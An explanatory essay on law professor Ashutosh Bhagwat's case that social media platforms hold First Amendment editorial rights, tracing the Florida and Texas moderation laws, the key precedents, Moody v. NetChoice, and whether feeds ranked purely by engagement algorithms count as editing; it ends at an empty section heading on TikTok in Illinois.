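# Ashutosh Bhagwat on whether platforms have editorial rights over what their algorithms show

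## Who is Ashutosh Bhagwat, and what dispute was he writing about?

Ashutosh Bhagwat is a law professor at the University of California, Davis, who writes on free speech and the regulation of communications. Since 2021 he has argued that the First Amendment, which bars US governments from abridging freedom of speech or of the press, gives companies such as Facebook and YouTube a right to choose what their users see. He calls this an "editorial right," modeled on a newspaper's right to decide what it prints. Also in 2021, Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. Two federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether states may do that.

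### Bhagwat's writing on platforms

Bhagwat came to the study of social media with a background in both regulated industries and free speech. According to his UC Davis School of Law faculty page, his fields include antitrust, energy law, telecommunications and constitutional law, and in 2011 California's governor appointed him to the board of the company that runs the state's high-voltage grid. He clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, one of the cases that the argument for editorial rights relies on. He published on the First Amendment and the "new mass media" as early as 1995.

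Bhagwat's first long treatment of platforms, *The Law of Facebook* (2021), mainly argues that Facebook's critics want incompatible things. For example, weakening the encryption of private messages would help to trace incitement to violence but reduce the privacy that other critics demand. Bhagwat discusses editorial control in response to Senator Josh Hawley's proposal to make platforms' legal immunity depend on an audit of their political neutrality. He argues that platforms, as "quasi-media entities," "almost certainly" have a First Amendment right to control what they carry, though a few pages later he writes "probably."

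Within the year, Bhagwat published his full argument in "Do Platforms Have Editorial Rights?", an article in the first issue of the *Journal of Free Speech Law*. He distinguishes several kinds of editorial right, traces how far courts have extended them to new communications technologies, and then considers whether platforms hold them. He concludes that platforms should have substantial editorial rights, though probably fewer than print newspapers.

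In *Why Social Media Platforms Are Not Common Carriers* (2022), Bhagwat took on the main rival theory. He asked whether platforms are common carriers, meaning businesses such as telephone companies that must serve all customers without discrimination and carry what they choose to send, and then whether the law should make them common carriers. In "The New Gatekeepers?" (2023), he turned to progressives who want platforms to filter out falsehoods as newspapers and television networks once did. In the revised version, *Social Media as the New Gatekeepers* (2025), he replies that the old gatekeepers depended on scarcity and a reputation for objectivity, neither of which is available online.

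That revised version is a chapter of *Killing the Messenger*, which Cambridge University Press published in September 2025 and made free to read. In the *Acknowledgments*, Bhagwat lists all four earlier pieces as sources for portions of the text, "before revisions." He also thanks Eugene Volokh, who founded the *Journal of Free Speech Law* and made him an executive editor. Three of the four pieces appeared in that journal. Bhagwat's case for editorial rights therefore has two main versions. He wrote the first before any appeals court had ruled on the Florida and Texas laws. For the second, the chapter *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers* (2025), he could draw on the Supreme Court's July 2024 decision.

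### What a platform does to a post, and whom the First Amendment binds

A platform can act against a post in three ways. It can remove the post, and in serious cases suspend the account behind it. It can leave the post up with a label, such as a warning or a link to a health authority. Or it can rank the post low, so that it stays on the service but appears in few people's feeds. Lawyers call these practices content moderation. Ranking is also part of algorithmic curation, the broader practice of using software to select and order posts for each user's feed. Most posts are never reviewed by a moderator or labeled, but every post in a ranked feed has been ranked by the software. Platforms have other functions too, and Volokh (2021), in an article for the same journal, treats hosting, recommendation and conversation separately.

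The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies, so a company does not violate it by closing someone's account, though people who lose accounts often say it does. The conservative commentator Dennis Prager made this argument when he sued YouTube for limiting access to his videos. He lost, and claims like his "have consistently failed," according to *Who Do You Sue*, an essay on how states and platforms share power over online speech.

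Some scholars have tried to get around the rule with *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), in which the Supreme Court held that a corporation that owned an entire town had to respect free speech on its streets. In *The Law of Facebook*, Bhagwat calls *Marsh* an outlier that later cases have not followed. He adds that if the theory succeeded, platforms would have the same duties as a government and would have to carry hate speech, most falsehoods and non-obscene pornography, since the First Amendment protects all of them.

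Bhagwat's work therefore addresses the reverse constitutional question, whether a company has rights against the government. A state's order to carry a post is government action, so the company may have First Amendment rights of its own to assert against the state.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which Congress enacted in 1996, also protects moderation, and people often confuse it with the constitutional right. Most of the statute's protection comes from two provisions.

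Under the first, Section 230(c)(1), the law does not treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what someone else posted. If a user writes that a neighbor is a thief, the neighbor can sue the user for defamation but generally cannot sue Facebook. Bhagwat thinks that without this rule, defamation suits alone would shut down social media as it now exists, because no company can check the truth of billions of posts.

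The second provision, Section 230(c)(2), instead protects a service from liability for restricting, in good faith, material it considers objectionable, even if the Constitution protects that material. In testimony to a U.S. House committee, Franks (2024) called this provision the heart of the statute, a "Good Samaritan" rule for companies that clean up their own sites.

Congress can withdraw the immunity it granted in Section 230, and in 2018 it did so for platforms that knowingly facilitate sex trafficking. It cannot repeal a constitutional right, so if Bhagwat is correct, a platform could still resist a law requiring political neutrality even after Congress had repealed Section 230.

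### The Florida and Texas laws

On January 6, 2021, supporters of President Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol. Facebook and Twitter suspended his accounts that day and soon made the suspensions indefinite or permanent. Republican politicians had complained for years that the platforms favored the left, and the removal of a sitting president led to legislation. In April, Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that lawmakers might regulate platforms as common carriers. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, signed S.B. 7072 in May, saying it would stop "Big Tech" from discriminating in favor of "the dominant Silicon Valley ideology." Texas enacted HB 20 in September.

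Whether the platforms had been biased is harder to establish, and Bhagwat calls the evidence weak. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Rand of MIT and his coauthors found that pro-Trump users of Twitter were more likely than pro-Biden users to be suspended around the 2020 election. But pro-Trump users also linked far more often to low-quality news sites, and this held even when Republican laypeople judged the quality. The researchers did not examine why individual users were suspended, so bias remains possible, but a difference in suspension rates cannot prove it.

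Florida's law covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or at least 100 million monthly users. It barred them from suspending candidates for office, with fines of up to $250,000 a day if the candidate was running statewide. It also barred them from using algorithms to hide or promote posts by or about candidates, and from removing or demoting the work of a "journalistic enterprise" because of its content. Platforms had to apply their rules consistently and explain individual moderation decisions to the users affected.

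Texas's rule was shorter but much broader. HB 20 applied to platforms with more than 50 million monthly users in the United States, and it forbade them to "censor" anyone based on viewpoint or location within Texas. The law defined censoring to include demoting content as well as removing it, so it covered ranking. It allowed some exceptions, including unlawful expression and certain specific threats of violence. Platforms also had to explain removals and offer an appeal.

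Under Texas's HB 20, a platform could still have removed nudity, since a ban on nudity doesn't favor any viewpoint. But the Supreme Court treats hateful opinions as viewpoints, so a ban on hate speech discriminates by viewpoint. Bhagwat concludes that HB 20 would have forced Facebook to reverse its 2020 ban on Holocaust denial.

Both legislatures described platforms as common carriers. In court, the two states claimed that the Constitution gave them leeway to impose antidiscrimination rules on private firms with great control over the speech environment, according to Tebbe's *First Amendment Inversion* (2026). Tebbe notes that this was politically odd because conservatives had until then supported strong speech protections for corporations.

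### The precedents

The Supreme Court had never ruled on a social media feed, but it had decided a series of cases about older private channels for speech. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Editorial Discretion* traces these cases back to the early twentieth century, though the Court did not always use the term "editorial discretion." Four of the cases favor the platforms.

*Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974) concerned a Florida law that gave political candidates a right to reply in any newspaper that attacked them. The Supreme Court struck the law down, holding that a government may not compel editors to publish what they have decided to leave out. TechFreedom (2023), a think tank that opposes laws like Florida's, stresses that the newspaper won even though the Court accepted that it had a near monopoly on local news.

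In *Pacific Gas and Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (1986), a California utility mailed a newsletter with its bills, and the state regulator ordered it to share the envelope with a consumer group that opposed the utility. The Court ruled that the regulator could not make the utility distribute a message it disagreed with.

*Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994) is less clear-cut. A federal law required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, and the Court agreed that the First Amendment applied because choosing channels involves editorial discretion. But it found that the rule did not depend on what the stations said, so it declined to use strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest and be narrowly drawn. In 1997 the Court upheld the rule by five votes to four, despite the cable companies' editorial right.

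*Hurley v. Irish-American Gay, Lesbian and Bisexual Group of Boston* (1995) arose when the private organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade turned away a group that wanted to march under its own banner. Massachusetts courts ordered the organizers to admit the group under a state antidiscrimination law. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the choice of marchers was expression, even though the organizers had let in almost everyone else and had no single message.

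Two cases support the opposite view. In *PruneYard Shopping Center v. Robins* (1980), high school students wanted to collect signatures in a privately owned California mall, and the state's constitution gave them a right to do so. The Court held that this did not violate the owner's First Amendment rights, reasoning that shoppers were unlikely to mistake the students' views for the owner's and that the owner could put up signs disclaiming them.

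*Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006) involved law schools that restricted military recruiters because of the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Congress threatened to withhold federal money from their universities unless the recruiters got the same access as other employers. The Court unanimously upheld the condition, reasoning that schools do not speak when they host job interviews and that they remained free to criticize the policy.

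From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required radio and television stations to give balanced coverage to public issues. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1969 because broadcast frequencies were scarce. The Court never extended that reasoning to newspapers, and in 1973 it refused to treat broadcasters as common carriers.

### Two appeals courts, two answers

NetChoice and a second trade association, whose members include the owners of Facebook and YouTube, sued both states. The Florida case reached the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for that region, which ruled in May 2022 that most of S.B. 7072 was probably unconstitutional. It let most of the disclosure rules stand, but not the duty to explain individual decisions. The judges wrote that decisions about what to permit, prohibit or deprioritize "fit comfortably within the Supreme Court's editorial-judgment precedents." TechFreedom's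 *HB 770 Testimony* (2023) quotes this passage and points out that Republican presidents had appointed the whole panel. The judges also agreed unanimously that platforms are not common carriers and, as *What's in a Name* (2023) explains, that Florida could not change the constitutional analysis by calling them that.

Four months later the Fifth Circuit upheld the Texas law in full. The court did not consider content moderation to be speech. It reasoned that a newspaper editor reads and selects material before publication, while a platform publishes nearly everything and removes a little of it afterward. The court also doubted that "editorial discretion" was a separate category of protected expression. It asked instead whether HB 20 forced the platforms to speak or interfered with their own speech, and found that it did neither. It compared the platforms to the mall in *PruneYard* and the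 law schools in *FAIR*.

The disagreement is about what a feed resembles. If the selection and ordering of posts is a product with its own character, like a parade or a front page, *Hurley* and *Tornillo* govern. The Fifth Circuit's comparison works better if a feed is a space that other people just pass through. That comparison is strongest for the many posts that no employee sees, and weaker where a company has written and enforces a rule against a kind of content.

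NetChoice brought facial challenges, which attack a law as a whole, usually before anyone has enforced it. In an as-applied challenge, a company contests only a particular use of the law, such as an order to restore one suspended account. A facial challenge can block the whole law but is harder to win. Even in free speech cases, where the standard is somewhat easier, the challenger must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A court must therefore determine everything the law covers. These two statutes might cover direct messages or email as well as Facebook's News Feed, but both appeals courts had concentrated on the feeds.

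## What are editorial rights, and why does Bhagwat think platforms have them?

Bhagwat uses "editorial rights" for a media owner's First Amendment rights to decide what to carry, leave out and emphasize, even if other people wrote all of it. His theory requires editorial discretion to be a separate category of protected expression, and the Fifth Circuit doubted that it is. In 2021 he thought platforms probably have fewer editorial rights than newspapers, according to the abstract that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted. In the chapter on common carriers in his 2025 book, he describes the different kinds of editorial rights in detail and gives reasons for treating platforms differently.

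### A third right

US courts protect a person's right to express ideas and to spread them. Since 1943, when the Supreme Court ruled that public schools could not make children salute the flag, courts have also protected a right not to express a message the government has chosen. Bhagwat argues that editorial rights are related to both rights but distinct from them.

If a law forbids a platform to carry posts praising some drug, the platform cannot complain that the state has suppressed its own speech, because the law silences only the users who wrote the posts. Nor can it complain of compelled speech, since the state has ordered it to carry less. An order to carry a post looks more like compulsion, but few readers assume that Facebook agrees with what its users write, and the right to refuse a post, as Bhagwat understands it, does not depend on readers making that mistake. He thinks the First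 Amendment's guarantee of a free press is a more plausible source for this right than its guarantee of free speech.

Whether editorial rights are separate can affect the outcome of a case. If they are, a court can agree with the Fifth Circuit that Texas's HB 20 neither forced platforms to speak nor interfered with their own speech, and still find a violation. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay supports Bhagwat on the precedents, tracing a long line of lower-court decisions, some by the Fifth Circuit itself, that treat editorial discretion as an independent part of the freedom of speech.

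### Including, excluding and arranging

Bhagwat describes a positive editorial right to include lawful content that the government disfavors, and a negative editorial right to exclude content that the government wants carried. Media owners also have a right to decide how they present what they carry. Newspaper editors do this when they choose the front page, broadcasters when they fill prime time, and cable companies when they give a favored channel a low number. Platforms do the equivalent when they decide which posts to put high in a feed.

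Bhagwat considers the positive right the strongest. Governments that want to control public debate usually silence speech they dislike, and a ban on carrying a post also violates the rights of the user who wrote it. If the user sued, courts would therefore presume the ban unconstitutional and apply strict scrutiny. Bhagwat would let the platform bring the same challenge in its own name, which matters because most users won't hire a lawyer over a deleted post.

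His ranking conflicts with a 1988 Supreme Court decision that described compelled speech and compelled silence as constitutionally equivalent. Bhagwat replies in a footnote that nobody can take this entirely seriously, because the law already requires so many disclosures from advertisers and political campaigns.

The negative right also creates a presumption against the government, though a weaker one. Forced inclusion makes it harder for a platform to offer a coherent experience and for groups of users to develop shared views, and it can give the state's preferred opinions more prominence than the public would. But Bhagwat thinks forced inclusion burdens a platform less than a newspaper. Platforms already consist mostly of other people's material, over which they have only modest control. The large ones also have plenty of space, whereas a newspaper that must print a reply has to cut something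 else or pay for another page.

He attaches to this the condition that the platform must be free to say that the government required the content and that the company does not endorse it. Otherwise, readers might attribute the state's opinion to the platform or to other users. Even with a disclaimer, he would not let a state require messages that promote its own ideology or a private one it supports, such as messages against premarital sex or in favor of gun ownership. He is more tolerant of factual notices.

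The point about space is more convincing for storage than for attention. Facebook can host another million posts at little cost, but only one post can be at the top of a user's feed, and requiring Facebook to display something there pushes something else down. Bhagwat partly allows for this when he says that required content must stay modest in quantity or it will crowd out what platforms and users prefer. He ranks the positive and negative rights by strength but does not say where the right to arrange content belongs in that ranking.

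### Why platforms qualify

Bhagwat bases his argument on the fact that platforms design a particular experience for their users. Facebook writes rules about nudity and hate speech, enforces them, and keeps adjusting the software that selects what each person sees, whereas a telephone company transmits whatever its customers say. Bhagwat quotes the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie, who called moderation "the commodity that platforms offer."

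He also argues from the purpose of free speech. He thinks public debate is better because Fox News and CNN differ, even though many people choose the channel they already agree with. Citizens need to argue across political lines, but they also need places to work out their views among people who share them. A neutrality rule would stop platforms from offering distinct packages of content for users to choose from. Bhagwat compares such a rule to a law requiring Fox News to give airtime to the liberal host Rachel Maddow.

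One objection is that the biggest platforms don't need a right to pursue a political line, since they deny having one. Bhagwat answers that the First Amendment protects entertainment as well as politics, and that platforms shape their feeds to be engaging whether or not they favor a party. He also disputes the platforms' denial, because Facebook's ban on nudity led to fights about values, over photographs of breastfeeding and the "Napalm Girl" picture from the Vietnam War. In any case, he adds, people keep a constitutional right even if they don't use it, since otherwise only current gun owners would have a right to bear arms.

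The factual argument is the stronger of the two, because nobody disputes that the companies write rules and rank posts. The argument from public debate works best for a service with a recognizable character, such as Donald Trump's Truth Social, and less well for Facebook, which has close to two billion daily users of every political persuasion. Bhagwat says that platforms' reliance on users' posts strengthens the case for editorial rights, because it lets ordinary people take part in debates that only leaders with access to a press used to shape. But he also says this reliance is one reason forced inclusion harms a platform less than a newspaper. The two claims are compatible, since the first is about whether the right exists and the second is about how much a law burdens it, but together they give platforms a right that is easier to override than a newspaper's.

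### Are platforms common carriers?

If platforms were common carriers, the government could require them to carry all lawful posts, and they would have little use for editorial rights. In his 2021 opinion, Justice Thomas listed features that courts and scholars have associated with common carriers: market power, an offer to serve the public, importance to the public interest, a place in the transportation or communications industries, and special favors from government. He thought platforms had all of them.

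Bhagwat relies on Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, to show that most of these features never defined common carriers. Standard Oil had a monopoly but was not a common carrier. Inns in large cities had to accept all customers despite having plenty of competitors. Courts have refused to treat cable companies or television stations as common carriers, though both are in communications and often have government franchises or licenses. The Supreme Court recognized in 1934 that the phrase "public interest" does not identify any particular kind of business.

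The remaining test is whether a business offers to serve everyone, or "holding out," which Yoo considers the most widely accepted test. That offer alone cannot make a business a common carrier, because Walmart also serves everyone. In his 2022 essay, Bhagwat draws a further requirement from a 1966 order of the Federal Communications Commission and two later decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington. A communications carrier must transmit messages that its customers alone choose. Platforms fail this test because they select content, which is what Thomas, Florida and Texas complained about. Bhagwat concludes that the states were calling platforms common carriers because platforms do not behave like them.

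The reply works against the claim that platforms already are common carriers, but it is weaker against the claim that a legislature may make them so. Bhagwat himself says that courts disagreed about telephone companies until Congress classified them as common carriers in 1910. Yoo responds in *What's in a Name*, as the Eleventh Circuit did, that the label makes no significant difference to the constitutional analysis.

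Reid (2024), in *Uncommon Carriage*, questions whether common carriage is a coherent body of law and whether it helps in judging internet regulation. Eugene Volokh, however, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *My "Treating Social Media Platforms Like Common Carriers?"*, described a "plausible (though far from open-and-shut)" argument that fear of economic power turning into political power could justify a ban on viewpoint discrimination. Bhagwat acknowledges a 2024 article in which two Vanderbilt professors conclude that internet platforms qualify as common carriers under the common law, but he replies that their version of common carriage would permit much of what Florida and Texas wanted to stop.

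### The Section 230 bargain

Adam Candeub, a law professor at Michigan State University whom Thomas cited, offered a different theory, that common carriage has historically been a bargain in which a business gets relief from liability and gives up some use of its market power in return. In his view, Section 230 gave platforms that relief, so the public can ask for equal treatment in exchange. In 2022 Bhagwat called this the best argument for treating platforms as common carriers, but rejected it as "incoherent."

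Bhagwat argues that Congress wrote Section 230(c)(2) to encourage companies to remove offensive but lawful material, and that a duty to carry all lawful material would forbid them from doing so. Thomas, Candeub and Volokh have each suggested reading parts of Section 230 more narrowly, but Bhagwat thinks this would make the bargain worse. Platforms could then be liable for carrying posts they had reason to know were illegal and for removing posts that turned out to be lawful. With billions of posts, they would constantly make both mistakes.

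Bhagwat's argument shows that platforms did not accept a duty of neutrality in 1996, but Congress could still propose one by repealing Section 230(c)(2) and offering immunity only to companies that carry everything. Platforms would need a constitutional argument to challenge that condition.

### *Boy Scouts v. Dale*

Bhagwat finds that argument in *Hurley*, the parade case, and in *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000). The Scouts expelled James Dale, an assistant scoutmaster in New Jersey, after learning that he was gay. He sued under a state law against discrimination in "places of public accommodation." New Jersey's highest court held that the Boy Scouts were such a place and had broken the law, but the US Supreme Court reversed 5–4. The majority accepted the Scouts' assertion that keeping Dale as a leader would interfere with their message, and observed that New Jersey had stretched the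 category far beyond traditional examples such as inns and trains.

Bhagwat concludes that a legislature cannot remove an organization's First Amendment rights by giving it a new label, and that courts should be especially suspicious when the label does not fit historically. In the 2022 essay, he argues that even the four dissenting justices in the Scouts case support his position. They objected that New Jersey had only required the Scouts to keep a person who had never discussed homosexuality with his troop. On Bhagwat's reading, all nine justices agreed that the Scouts could forbid their leaders to advocate views on the subject. Texas wanted platforms to carry the views themselves, so its law should be easier to strike down.

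This fits Texas's law better than Florida's, whose ban on suspending candidates depended on who the user was. The Scouts, who claimed a moral position that they wanted to teach, also differ somewhat from a company that sells advertising to a general audience. *Hurley* is the closer precedent, as Bhagwat says, because the parade organizers had no single message. He distinguishes the shopping mall and law school cases by arguing that neither a mall nor a recruiting visit is inherently expressive.

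### Would users and advertisers leave?

Bhagwat also thinks common carriage would be bad policy. Platforms could not remove lawful but offensive posts or rank them lower. Most users would leave, advertisers would follow to protect their brands, and the platforms would eventually fail.

His evidence is Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in October 2022, later relaxing its moderation and renaming it X. Bhagwat writes that its advertising revenue fell 59 percent "in the ensuing six months," partly because of hate speech and pornography. But in the New York Times article he cites, *Twitter’s U.S. Ad Sales Plunge 59% as Woes Continue*, that figure covers only US advertising in the five weeks from April 1, 2023. An internal company presentation put revenue for that period at $88 million, down 59 percent from a year earlier. Wagner (2023), in *Elon Musk’s X is seeing ad revenue plunge by half*, reported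 that X was heading for about $2.5 billion in advertising revenue for the whole of 2023, roughly half of what it had earned in prior years.

A fall of half in a year is still severe, and it supports the prediction about advertisers. The evidence for the prediction about users is weaker. Bhagwat cites 229 million daily users in 2022 and 174 million in February 2024, a drop of about a quarter, though the numbers come from different sources. X also stayed in business and kept some rules of its own. Musk changed much more than moderation, and advertisers who left could buy space on Instagram. A law that bound every large platform would remove that option, so advertisers might tolerate more than they did at Twitter.

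### Scale and democracy

Kyle Langvardt, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, questioned the newspaper comparison in the same 2021 symposium as Bhagwat. In his abstract for "Can the First Amendment Scale?", printed in The Volokh Conspiracy, he accepts that leaving editors alone promotes free speech when they handle a relatively small amount of material. But he argues that at the scale of Facebook, which handles millions of items a day, the same policy gives a few companies "unchecked censorial power." In *Introduction Platform Governance* (2024), he adds that US platforms make these decisions mostly without legal constraint.

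Bhagwat (2025) gives his best answer in the book's last chapter, *Some Ways Forward*. He argues that officials always have a motive to suppress criticism of themselves, while platforms want more speech because they earn money by attracting as many users as possible. Governments can also fine and imprison people, but Facebook can only close their accounts. These are good reasons to fear the state more than the companies, though they do not provide the check on the companies that Langvardt finds missing.

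Langvardt acknowledges that supplying one would require courts to weaken the idea of editorial discretion and accept a smaller role in defining the law of free speech, and he thinks both changes carry significant risks. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) summarizes his later work with Alan Rozenshtein. They argue that users and the listening public also have First Amendment interests, and that some limits on platforms could serve those interests, but they consider the Florida and Texas laws poorly designed.

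In *The Disintegration of Free Speech*, Mei (2026) objects to the overall direction of the law. She argues that the Supreme Court once mainly protected the free circulation of information, but since the 1970s has increasingly protected the autonomy of whoever controls a publication. She agrees with Bhagwat that current doctrine probably makes laws regulating moderation unconstitutional, whether they come from Texas or California. But she objects that judges now use the First Amendment, which was meant to serve democratic self-government, to strike down laws that try to protect elections and children, making it "a generalized veto on governance itself."

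Bhagwat defends editorial autonomy as a way to give citizens a choice among differing outlets, so he would reject Mei's view that it has lost its democratic purpose. Their disagreement is partly about facts. Autonomy for each owner gives the public variety if users can choose among platforms with different rules, but it mainly protects the owners if a few companies with similar rules control most of the audience.

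### Can excluded users go elsewhere?

In the chapter on common carriers, Bhagwat writes that a group that Facebook bans can move to Parler, Truth Social or Telegram, whereas a group that the government bans has nowhere to go. Bambauer, Rollins and Yesue (2022) make a related argument in *Platforms*: even the dominant companies are not really a chokepoint, because aggressive changes to what they show will drive users away.

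In the last chapter, however, Bhagwat describes the industry as "famously highly concentrated." He criticizes regulators for letting Facebook buy Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014 with almost no scrutiny, though he does not claim that either purchase broke the law. He still maintains that people whom the large platforms exclude can use services such as Telegram.

Both statements can be true, because finding another place to post is easier than finding another audience. Few banned users can start a company, as Trump did with Truth Social. Parler is an awkward example for Bhagwat, because he had reported in the 2022 essay that Apple and Google removed it from their app stores in January 2021 and that Amazon stopped hosting it. The threat of users leaving also protects popular speech better than unpopular speech. Bhagwat says platforms gain from suppressing a view when it is likely to scare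 off a significant share of their users. A platform also loses least when the people who hold such a view leave.

Bhagwat prefers to address concentration through antitrust law rather than rules about content, and in 2022 he suggested that undoing Facebook's purchase of Instagram should be "on the table." In *Platform Federalism*, Monteiro (2026) also opposes neutrality rules, arguing that they make moderation impossible and so harm the users they are meant to protect. But Monteiro does not think that users' freedom to leave has kept platforms in check, and proposes giving users collective power over the platforms they already use.

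## Did the Supreme Court agree, and does the right cover ranking by algorithm?

The Supreme Court decided the Florida and Texas cases together in *Moody v. NetChoice* on July 1, 2024. A majority concluded that Facebook and YouTube make protected editorial choices when they apply their content rules to their main feeds. But the justices struck down neither law, and they left open whether the First Amendment protects a feed that only shows users more of what they have already watched.

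### What the Court decided

All nine justices agreed to throw out both appeals court rulings and send the cases back, because a facial challenge requires a court to consider everything a law covers and neither court had done so. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Supreme Court, asked how the laws would affect Gmail's filtering of messages, Etsy's display of customer reviews or Venmo's handling of payments between friends. A company might make editorial choices when it assembles a feed but not when it transmits direct messages.

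Kagan went further because she expected the Fifth Circuit would otherwise repeat its mistakes. Six justices, including her, joined the part of the opinion that draws three principles from the newspaper, utility, cable and parade cases. First, the First Amendment applies when the government orders a company that compiles other people's speech into an expressive product to include messages it would rather leave out. Second, it applies even if the company accepts nearly everything. Third, the government cannot justify such an order by saying it wants a better balance of opinions. Kagan explained that the mall in *PruneYard* and the law schools in *FAIR* lost because they were not expressing anything when they hosted other speakers.

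Five justices then applied these principles to Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson did not join this part because she thought the lower courts should first establish how the regulated features work. The five noted that Facebook had removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from the News Feed in one quarter of 2021. Texas's HB 20 would have stopped Facebook from removing or demoting posts because they supported Nazi ideology or discouraged vaccination. The majority concluded that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing the law against these feeds. Texas's goal of correcting the mix of opinions failed even intermediate scrutiny, which is easier for a government to pass than strict scrutiny.

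Much of this matches what Bhagwat had argued since 2021, including that a platform's right does not depend on readers mistaking users' views for the company's. But Kagan treated editing as a form of speech, not as the separate right that Bhagwat describes. On her account, an order to host someone else's views raises a First Amendment problem "if, though only if," the company is engaged in expression of its own. This difference hardly matters for a written ban on hate speech, which is expressive under any theory. It could matter a great deal for a feed that software ranks by predicted behavior, because a company can choose how to build such a feed without expressing a view about anything in it.

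### How much of the opinion binds other courts?

Bhagwat reads the decision as a nearly complete victory. In his chapter on common carriers, he calls it "crystal clear" that the First Amendment fully protects the core moderation functions that shape users' feeds. He predicts that if Facebook and YouTube challenge the Florida and Texas laws as applied to those feeds, courts "will certainly" side with them. He accepts that states may be able to regulate email and direct messaging, which resemble traditional common carriage. In the book, published in September 2025, he still writes about what the two laws would do "if ever implemented."

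Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, agreed only that NetChoice had failed to prove its facial challenges. He called the rest of the majority opinion "nonbinding dicta," meaning remarks that were unnecessary to the result and that later courts need not follow. Kagan justified those remarks by saying that the Fifth Circuit could not weigh the law's applications properly if it misjudged the most important ones. Alito replied that NetChoice might lose its facial challenge even if Texas's law was unconstitutional as applied to both feeds. Thomas added that the lower courts should keep considering whether platforms are common carriers, a question the majority did not discuss.

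Bhagwat answers that "all sensible people understand that the writing is on the wall." This is persuasive as a prediction, since five justices have explained how they would view these feeds on the existing record, but it does not really address Alito's point about what binds a lower court. Kagan's wording was also more cautious than Bhagwat's summary; she wrote about what the "current record" indicated and what Texas was "not likely" to achieve. Reid (2026), in *Moody v. Netchoice and Telecom Law's First Amendment*, calls the ruling "enigmatic" and its five opinions "dicta-laden."

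The majority may also be less secure than it looks. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Free Speech and Private Power*, Eugene Volokh agrees that platforms have the same broad power over their curated feeds as newspapers have over their pages. But he counts perhaps five justices who are open to some limits: Alito, Thomas, Gorsuch, Jackson and Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined Kagan's opinion in full. Bhagwat's prediction is therefore more likely to hold where a company removes or demotes posts under its own written rules than where software ranks posts without such rules.

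### The feeds the Court set aside

In a footnote, the Supreme Court majority said it was not dealing with feeds "whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online," without regard to independent content standards. Kagan wrote that Facebook and YouTube had such standards and that the resulting judgments showed up in their main feeds. Bhagwat does not mention this reservation when he summarizes the decision.

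Barrett reasoned that if people decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision even if the algorithm does most of the deleting. She said the answer might be different if the algorithm just shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like. She also asked what would happen if a platform's owners used an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and relied on a large language model to determine what that meant, since a human may not have chosen to exclude any particular idea. Alito, who was more skeptical, pointed out that platforms may not know which factors their own systems use to rank posts, and asked whether an AI system's decisions are as expressive as an editor's.

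Suppose two companies are each deciding which of two videos to show the same user first. Both companies' software predicts that the user will watch a rant against an ethnic group for 50 seconds and a cooking lesson for 40. The first company has a written rule against hate speech, so its software cuts the rant's score by nine-tenths, from 50 to 5, and the cooking lesson goes first. The second company ranks by predicted watch time alone, so the rant goes first.

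HB 20 would forbid the first company to apply its penalty, so the rant would rise to the top against the company's wishes. That situation is very close to those in *Tornillo* and *Hurley*. HB 20 would not restrict the second company, which never demoted the rant for its viewpoint. A law against using people's viewing history would have nearly the reverse effect. The first company could keep its penalty for hate speech, though it would need another way to produce the initial scores. The second company would lose its whole method of ranking, but the state would not be forcing it to promote anything it had rejected.

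Barrett's question about AI tools complicates even the first company's case. People leave much more of the decision to the model when they give it a one-word instruction than when they set out their decision in a detailed rule, with definitions and examples, for it to apply.

### Do Bhagwat's replies cover predicted engagement?

Bhagwat aimed most of his replies at people who say the big platforms have no political line to protect. The second company in the example is a harder problem.

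Bhagwat's most relevant reply is that platforms constantly adjust their algorithms, for ideological as well as business reasons. An adjustment that demotes conspiracy theories clearly involves a judgment about content. A decision to maximize watch time is also deliberate, but it does not favor any kind of video. The constitutional scholar Jack Balkin thinks a deliberate decision is enough, because algorithms maximize engagement only when people program them to, and so serve human goals. The Harvard law student Zhao objects in a note, *TikTok After Moody*, that this reasoning would protect nearly everything, because even the designer of a purely chronological feed could claim to be sending the message that recent posts are relevant.

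Stuart Benjamin, another law professor, makes a better argument for the platforms. The cable companies in *Turner* chose channels partly by guessing what customers wanted, and the Court still treated their choices as editorial. Zhao responds that people who choose channels cannot avoid judging their subject and quality, while a model that receives only records of clicks and viewing does not evaluate either. This distinction is fair, but whether it applies depends on what data a particular model receives.

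His point about entertainment shows that a feed does not need a political message to be protected. But nobody doubts that the First Amendment protects the cooking lesson and its maker. The dispute is about whether the company adds its own expression by putting the lesson second.

Bhagwat is also right that rules on nudity or hate speech are ideological. This helps the first company, but it helps the second only if the company has such rules somewhere in its system and a court looks at the feed as a whole. Nearly every large platform has such rules, so Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier, whom Zhao quotes, think the group of feeds that the Court set aside is "probably close to nil."

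Finally, Bhagwat argues that a company does not lose a right by failing to use it. A platform that ranks only by watch time today could adopt a political line tomorrow, and a law against political lines would violate its rights now. A law restricting the use of viewing history would still let the platform adopt a political line, so this reply is strong against Texas's law but has little bearing on laws about personalization.

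### TikTok in Illinois

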